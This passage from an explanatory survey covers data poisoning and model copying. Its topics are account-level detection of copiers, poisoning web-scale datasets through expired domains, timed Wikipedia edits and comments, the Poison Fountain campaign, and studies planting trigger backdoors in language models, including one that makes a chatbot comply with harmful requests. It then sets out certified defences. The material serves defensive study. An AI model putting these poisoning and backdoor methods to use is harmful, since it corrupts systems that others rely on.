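Looking for near-duplicates also does little against someone who copies a classifier using varied, ordinary inputs, so providers look at account activity to detect this. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. They also recommend comparing records between companies, because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each one. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

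Anthropic has not published how often these tools miss a campaign or flag an honest customer. False alarms matter because honest customers far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, most of the closed accounts would be honest, so it needs either a more accurate detector or a milder response.

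新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. OpenAI also tests its defences with six AI models that act as attackers. These figures show that the company is looking for such accounts, but not how many it misses.

Providers can also make each answer less useful to copiers. 新智元 describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same base model, one on a stronger model's full reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users see. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers, which is riskier if the suspicion is wrong.

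Changing individual answers is a limited defence. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) smoothed a classifier's predictions so that similar inputs got the same label. This cut the success rate of an attack from 73% to 4% when the attacker tried to reconstruct typical training images, but an attacker could still copy the classifier with many queries.

A poisoner may be harder to spot than a company copying a language model, because many poisoning attacks need few queries. The 500 emails in the property inference attack would be normal traffic for a business customer, and they came from the attacker's own collection, so they need not be near-duplicates of one another. If the attacker queries a copy of the classifier on their own computer, the provider may not see the queries.

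## Can real attackers also write to the training data, and do they need queries?

An attacker who wants to use queries to guide poisoning must be able to both query the classifier and write to its training data. Some spam filters and malware scanners come close to giving outsiders both kinds of access. But the cheapest attacks that researchers have demonstrated, which target models trained on web data, need only write access.

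The simplest way to write to training data is to send a system the kind of input it learns from, as a spammer does. For models trained on web data, changing a web page may be enough. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker could change pages by buying expired domain names. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether comments on other people's websites could enter the training data of language models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI built to feed bad pages to web crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers searched for these pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many language models learn from.

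An attacker may also be able to break into a company's own database. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example.

### Read and write access in five kinds of system

| System | Who can query it | Who can write to its training data | Who sets the labels | How soon it retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on user reports | Anyone with a mailbox behind it; other senders get only indirect feedback, such as Graham-Cumming's web bugs | Anyone who sends it mail, as in Barreno and colleagues' watch example | Users, when they report or correct a message | Sometimes within minutes; Proofpoint said it updated its spam rules every five |
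| Malware scanner fed by submissions | Anyone who buys the product, as Suya and colleagues point out | Anyone who submits a file, as Suciu and colleagues did with thousands of altered apps | Other antivirus programs, in Suciu and colleagues' study | Depends on the vendor |
| Commercial image or moderation service | Any paying customer, in Google Cloud's case | Mainly the provider; outsiders too if it uses web images like those Carlini and colleagues studied | The provider, or captions already on the web | When the provider releases a new version |
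| Bank's internal fraud model | Cardholders and thieves, one payment at a time | The same people, through their payments, or an intruder like the one Bitton and colleagues describe | The bank, often after a customer disputes a payment | Depends on the bank; Bitton and colleagues' example company retrains hourly |
| Language model trained on web text | Anyone, once the model is public | Anyone who can publish a page or, as Graf and colleagues show, post a comment | Nobody, because the model learns to predict the text itself | Zhang and colleagues searched monthly web crawls, but new models come out less often |

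Banks generally don't publish how they train their fraud models, so most entries for the bank are inferences from how card payments work. Bitton and colleagues' example company is not a bank.

A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter has the best access to both queries and training data. They can send themselves a message, see whether it lands in the spam folder, and report it as legitimate, which also gives them some control over the label. But these reports train only the spammer's own filter if each user's filter learns only from that user's mail. If millions of users share a filter, the spammer may need many accounts to have any effect.

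An attacker who buys a malware scanner can query it freely and submit files to services that supply training data, but doesn't choose their labels. An attacker testing a bank's fraud model has to query it with real payments, and the bank may block the card after a few suspicious ones.

An attacker who wants to poison a language model has to write the poisoned text long before the model exists. They can query the previous version, but the next one may have a different architecture and much more training data. The old model's answers are therefore a weaker guide to the new model than a spam filter's answers are to its next version, because the filter retrains on mostly the same mail.

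### How experts rate the risk

Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and machine learning to compare kinds of access in pairs and say which was harder to get. The experts largely agreed. They rated the model file as the hardest to access, and also considered the training data and its labels difficult. They thought an attacker could easily get similar data from another source.

The researchers combined these answers with ratings of each attack's impact, complexity and performance to produce a severity score. Evasion attacks that need only hard labels, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, were among the most severe, as were attacks that copy a model through queries. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training set.

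In one worked example, a company's prediction service retrains every hour on data from an internal database. An evader only has to query the service, which is open to the internet, but a poisoner has to take over the company's web server, use it to reach the database, and exploit a flaw there to change the training data. The risk of each attack is the probability that every step works, multiplied by the impact.

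| Attack | Takes over web server | Changes database | Attack on the model works | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Not needed | Not needed | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

If the company instead trained on data that anyone could submit, the poisoner could skip the two break-ins, and the same calculation would put the risk from poisoning at 0.23, slightly higher than the risk from evasion. So the lower risk from poisoning in this example depends on the company keeping outsiders away from its data, which isn't the case for a spam filter that learns from incoming mail.

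These figures come from expert judgement and general vulnerability scores, not from counts of real attacks. The example also leaves out the common safeguard of trying a new model on a small share of live traffic before it replaces the old one. The experts considered systems with this safeguard far harder to attack.

Bitton and colleagues list query access as a requirement for every poisoning attack they cover, apparently because the attacker has to send the trained model the input it is meant to misclassify. That can take a single query after the poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need to learn anything about the decision boundary first.

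### Surveys and reported attacks

There is little public evidence about how often attackers poison deployed systems. Bitton and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 organisations by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, which found that practitioners lacked the knowledge and tools to protect their machine learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. Organisations can't report attacks they don't notice, so a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

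Carlini (2023) said in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the research on expired domains, that there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning. To look for signs that someone was already using expired domains to poison two image datasets, Carlini and colleagues had searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images.

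In the first dataset, the researchers found one match based on how similar the images looked. The domain's owner had bought it to resell and answered every image request with an advertisement. The researchers found no malicious changes in the second dataset, LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

Some more recent attempts target language models. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that groups spreading misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. One such group on Reddit had 46,000 followers by August. These groups had query access, since anyone could run the search and check the result, but they didn't need it to spread the claim. A search summary can also repeat a claim from a page retrieved during the search,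 so the case doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the false posts.

### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. When a domain name on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses, but can't change the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets and found that the software people used to download them rarely checked whether the images had changed.

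An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. The same $60 would buy about 14,000 predictions from Google Cloud's product search. The researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset to measure how many people would have received the poison, and recorded the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

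An attacker has much less time on Wikipedia, because editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes. But many training sets use official copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when an article will be copied and edit it just before. The false text then stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, as cited in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

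For both methods, the attacker needs to know how the dataset's makers or users collect the data. Querying a model wouldn't reveal which domains are for sale or when Wikipedia will copy an article.

### A near-constant number of documents

Even 0.01% of a dataset may be far more than an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

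The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

In other tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned a later stage of training so that a trigger would make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data in that stage from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

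Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In the German test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Two studies from 2026 included this later training, but they used smaller models and usually a much larger share of poisoned data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. In one test with a rare string as the trigger, the largest model gave the attacker's chosen output in 1.1% of attempts after the original training. After three more stages of training, it did so in 12.5% of attempts, with results ranging from 1.9% to 22.4%. The smallest model ended at 1.3%. So the backdoor could survive later training, but it worked much less reliably than Souly and colleagues'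 gibberish attack did before any later training.

Graf and colleagues tried to bias models towards a company without using a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred answers that favoured that company. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points.

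| Model size | Share of poison in the training text | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer users' requests, removed most of the effect, especially in the larger model. A backdoor may survive this training better because its examples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

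### How many comments an attacker would have to post

Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely a comment is to reach a language model's training data. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages rather than posting them on live sites.

1. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl.
2. Software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
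3. Filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance for a randomly chosen page. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

That number is probably too low for the gibberish backdoor. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Website owners may also delete comments or block automated posting. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies.

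### Why a trigger needs little knowledge of the boundary

Souly and colleagues' result does not contradict the earlier lower bound for linear classifiers, under which ten times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison. The results differ because clean data contain plenty of evidence about ordinary inputs but almost none about the trigger.

Suppose that in a simplified version of SpamBayes, the word "watch" appears in 500 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, so its score is 500 out of 600, or 83%. To lower the score to 50%, a spammer has to get 400 more messages containing the word into the training set, all labeled legitimate. If the filter has ten times as much mail in the same proportions, the spammer needs 4,000.

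But if the spammer makes up a word that appears in no genuine mail, 20 poison messages give it a score of 0%, however much other mail the filter has. The spammer can then add the word to a pitch. One such word may not get a very suspicious message across the boundary. The spammer could use queries to find out how many are needed, or plant ten and use them all.

The lower bound is consistent with this. It depends on how much worse the attacker's chosen model fits the clean data than a rival model does. Because the trigger rarely appears in clean data, a model with a backdoor can fit that data almost perfectly, which makes the bound close to zero. The proof covers only certain simple models, but the same reasoning may help explain Souly and colleagues' finding.

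An attacker who only wants to make a model worse doesn't need to locate the boundary either, since any wrong prediction serves the goal. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes required only a word list. But general damage, unlike a backdoor, has to overcome the clean data, so it should usually take more poison as the dataset grows.

### Changing the prediction on one unmodified input

When the attacker can't add a trigger to the target, the clean data around the target matter much more. Queries are more useful in this case, mainly because they help the attacker choose among possible targets.

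Carlini and colleagues made a model misclassify a chosen image without querying a victim's model. They picked images from LAION-400M that had captions naming the wrong class and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on the result. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsuitable for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

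The attacker in these tests needs the target image and the public list of captions, but doesn't need to know how far the target is from the boundary. That distance might help explain why the first attack failed 40% of the time. The researchers did not compare this attacker with one who could also query an earlier model, so we don't know how much queries would help here.

The dataset's size also helped the attacker. Nobody can check hundreds of millions of images by hand, so a poisoned image doesn't have to match its caption. If people did check each image, the attacker would need less obvious poison and might need a surrogate model or queries to find it.

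### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a campaign to poison AI models through the web. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026, though Zhang and colleagues date the release to December 2025. On its website, the project said it wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who take part send crawlers to a service that generates a new page of faulty code or text for each request. The method requires no access to the target models and no queries.

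Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August and checked 322 by hand. They found at least one error in 68% of those, such as an invented fact or broken logic. In one example, a news report about a baseball game named a team that does not exist.

The faulty code was hard to filter out. A public set of filters for training data let through 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But those filters work on files from code repositories, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository. For text, between 0.1% and 50.8% got through, depending on the filters.

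Few of these pages have turned up in public data. Common Crawl stored 14 of them between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own site. Another site that ran Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

Some participants may be limiting the campaign's reach. By default, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for online forums, adds the poisoned pages to the site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should skip. The poison then reaches only crawlers that ignore the file.

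At least one page from a similar tool, Nepenthes, has reached a published training set. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from the maze in the same period, so the filters had removed nearly all of them.

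Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and Futurism reported no measured effect, so we don't know whether the campaign has damaged any model. The 14 archived pages are far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those documents also trained the model to give the same response to one trigger, while Poison Fountain's pages contain many unrelated errors that compete with a huge amount of correct code and text.

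## Should a defence be judged against an attacker with unlimited queries?

Poison Fountain requires no queries, but a defender can't assume that the next attacker will work the same way. How much access to assume depends on the purpose of the test. A guarantee should hold even if the attacker knows everything about the training process, which is more than unlimited queries can reveal. An estimate of present risk should use the access that attackers have, which is usually less than unlimited queries. Assuming unlimited queries therefore often suits neither purpose.

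### The case for overestimating the attacker

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often some or all of the training set. They think this is accurate in most cases, but if they are wrong, they would rather have overestimated the attacker, as is common in computer security.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) make a similar assumption in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway, citing Tramèr and colleagues' work on copying models as evidence.

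That evidence is weaker for poisoning, because queries may not reveal the learning algorithm or the size of the training set. A poisoner would have to learn those some other way, for instance from a leak.

A better reason to assume a strong attacker is that a defence can stop one attack and fail against another. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence called RONI, which trains a spam filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that make the filter noticeably less accurate. RONI caught every email in the dictionary attack. It did much worse against an attacker who tried to block one legitimate email by filling the poison with words the email was likely to contain. Even when the attacker guessed every word correctly, RONI rejected only 25% of the poison, probably because blocking one email hardly affects the filter's accuracy on other emails.

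### The case for realistic attackers

Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. Their attack on a malware detector almost always failed when the attacker didn't know most of the detector's features. A company that keeps most of its detector's features secret would greatly overestimate its present risk by assuming an attacker with full knowledge.

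*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about the access their systems give outsiders. Of these, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share allowed an unlimited number. Only 13.3% allowed a number in between, and the rest didn't answer. Unlimited queries are therefore a realistic assumption for about one in six of these systems.

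Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and only 4.7% of participants reported that outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs. These figures may understate the risk of poisoning, because 10% of the participants whose training data were closed to outsiders still took more than three-quarters of the data from public sources, which an attacker might be able to change. They may also overstate it, because the survey covered access in general, and outsiders who can read data can't necessarily alter them.

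Grosse and colleagues also compared participants' answers with a review of poisoning research, in which most attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Few participants drew that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. However, some attacks need far less poison, such as the one by Souly and colleagues, which used 250 documents.

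Both positions are right, but about different claims. An attack is more alarming if the attacker needed little knowledge, while a defence is more reassuring if it withstood an attacker who knew a lot. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker didn't know which defence the victim used and still got past most of the defences tested. An attacker who did know could presumably do at least as well.

### Certified defences

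A certified defence comes with a proof that limits the damage any attack can do within a given budget, usually the number of training examples the attacker can add or change. The proof covers every possible choice of poison within that budget, including whatever an attacker would choose after unlimited queries, so the guarantee holds however many queries the attacker makes.

Steinhardt and colleagues' method applies to a defender who discards outliers and trains a linear classifier on the remaining data. Suppose there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poison points. If $F$ is the set of points that the outlier filter lets through, the trained classifier's average loss on the clean data is at most about

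$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The first term is the average loss of some model $\theta$ on the clean data $D_c$. The second is the most that the poison could add to it. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of $\theta$, whatever the poison. For example, suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.1 and its loss on any point in $F$ is at most 2. Adding 3% poison then can't push the trained model's average clean loss above 0.1 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16.

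Steinhardt and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about new inputs by assuming that the clean data are representative and that the filter removes little of value from them. With 30% poison, they certify an error rate of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and at most 10% for telling dogs from fish.

But these results assume an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. The guarantees also depend on the dataset. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the ideal filter, because the many irrelevant words give an attacker more ways to build poison that looks normal.

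### Exact certificates

A bound like this may be much higher than the damage any attack could do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, describes a way to find the true worst case. It expresses the attacker's options, every step of training and the final predictions as one large optimisation problem. A solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from that attack equals the limit, the solver has found the worst possible attack.

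So far this works only for very small models. The experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. In a test with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst if the attacker flipped up to five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion to choose six. With six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid upper limit on the damage. In another test, it found the worst way to change 50 of 320 numerical labels by a limited amount.

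These certificates also apply only to one random starting point and one order of the training data. If the defender retrains with a different random seed, the worst case may change.

### Voting among separately trained models

A simpler kind of certificate works for much larger models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poison point enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers classify a message as spam and 30 as legitimate. An attacker who adds 19 poison points can at most change the vote to 51 against 49, so the message is still classified as spam.

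Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 added images. For small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the number of added images was only nine.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the idea to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to switch the models' joint selection to a tool of the attacker's choice.

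With this guarantee, each copy learns from only 100 examples and responses are much slower. Together the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, but a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

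The proof assumes that a single poison point can change a classifier's vote to anything the attacker likes, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many flipped labels it would take to change each vote. On small colour photographs, they certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. For some images, a single model trained on all 50,000 examples was certified against 1,000 flips. These results cover only changed labels, and they are exact for infinitely wide neural networks but approximate for real ones.

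Voting among classifiers would be hard to improve on by more than a constant factor if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true and each classifier uses the most data-efficient learning algorithm.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, but only up to a set limit on how much training data the attacker can poison. An attacker could have controlled 40,000 images in LAION-400M for $60. To certify a prediction against that many poisoned images, the defender would need more than 80,000 classifiers, each trained on about 5,000 images, even if all the classifiers agreed. The defender therefore still needs a realistic estimate of the attacker's abilities to set the limit.

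The budget also has to include poison from earlier rounds. If an attacker adds ten points a month and the defender never deletes old data, a certificate against 100 points stops applying in the eleventh month.

Certificates usually assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data and chooses each poison point in response. They place no limit on what this attacker can observe, partly because queries to a prediction service can reveal a model's hidden parameters. They derive an upper bound on the average damage over time, but could compute it only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers with two classes.

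Query access can still matter when an attacker chooses a target. In a voting system, the certificate for an input depends on the winning class's lead. A service that returns vote shares as confidence scores therefore reveals which inputs are easiest to attack. Each guarantee still holds, but a median certificate of 249 offers little reassurance if the attacker can search for an input with a certificate of 3. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* argues that, in tests without certificates, an average over random targets similarly hides how much the difficulty varies, and that defenders should find and protect their most vulnerable inputs.

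### What hiding predictions achieves

Most deployed systems have no certificate, so their owners may also want to use secrecy to make attacks harder. Hiding predictions stops an attacker from comparing possible targets and from checking whether earlier poison worked. This probably helps most in systems that learn from every batch of inputs, like those Su and colleagues attacked.

Limiting queries does much less against an attacker who has similar data and can train a surrogate without queries, as Jagielski and colleagues' attacker did. It also doesn't stop someone from buying an expired domain or planting a trigger.

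Hiding predictions also makes a classifier less useful, since customers are usually paying for the predictions. For example, a spam filter's decisions can't be hidden from the people whose mail it sorts.

Other secrets may protect better against poisoning. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often keep some features secret. In their tests, this protected the malware detector much better than the image classifier. Keeping the training data secret could also help, but Barreno and colleagues point out that this is difficult if the data must also represent what the system will see in use. A defender can reasonably use secrecy to make attacks harder, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on it.

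### A form for stating a threat model

Many disagreements about attackers come from leaving part of the threat model unstated. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of attacks that use explanations, recommends specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, other data and query budget, and which predictions and explanations they see. For poisoning, we also need to know what the attacker can write and when the model retrains. *FRAME* has separate fields for label access and retraining frequency.

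The table combines these into a short form, filled in for the version of the SpamBayes dictionary attack that used words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

| Question | Dictionary attack on SpamBayes |
|---|---|
| What is the goal? | Make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the user stops using it |
| What does the attacker know about the model? | That it learns by counting words |
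| What data does the attacker have? | A list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, but none of the victim's mail |
| What output does the attacker see? | None |
| How many queries can the attacker make, and when? | None needed, before or after the poisoning |
| How much can the attacker write? | 1% of the training set, or about ten emails in an inbox of 1,000, with any text but limited control over the headers |
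| Who controls the labels? | The defender, who labels all the attack emails as spam |
| When does the model retrain? | Once, after the attack emails arrive |

In Barreno and colleagues' tests, this attack reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly from 97% to 47%. Poison containing every possible word reduced it to about 5%. Unlimited queries might help the attacker find words missing from the Usenet list, but the attack already makes the filter useless without those queries.
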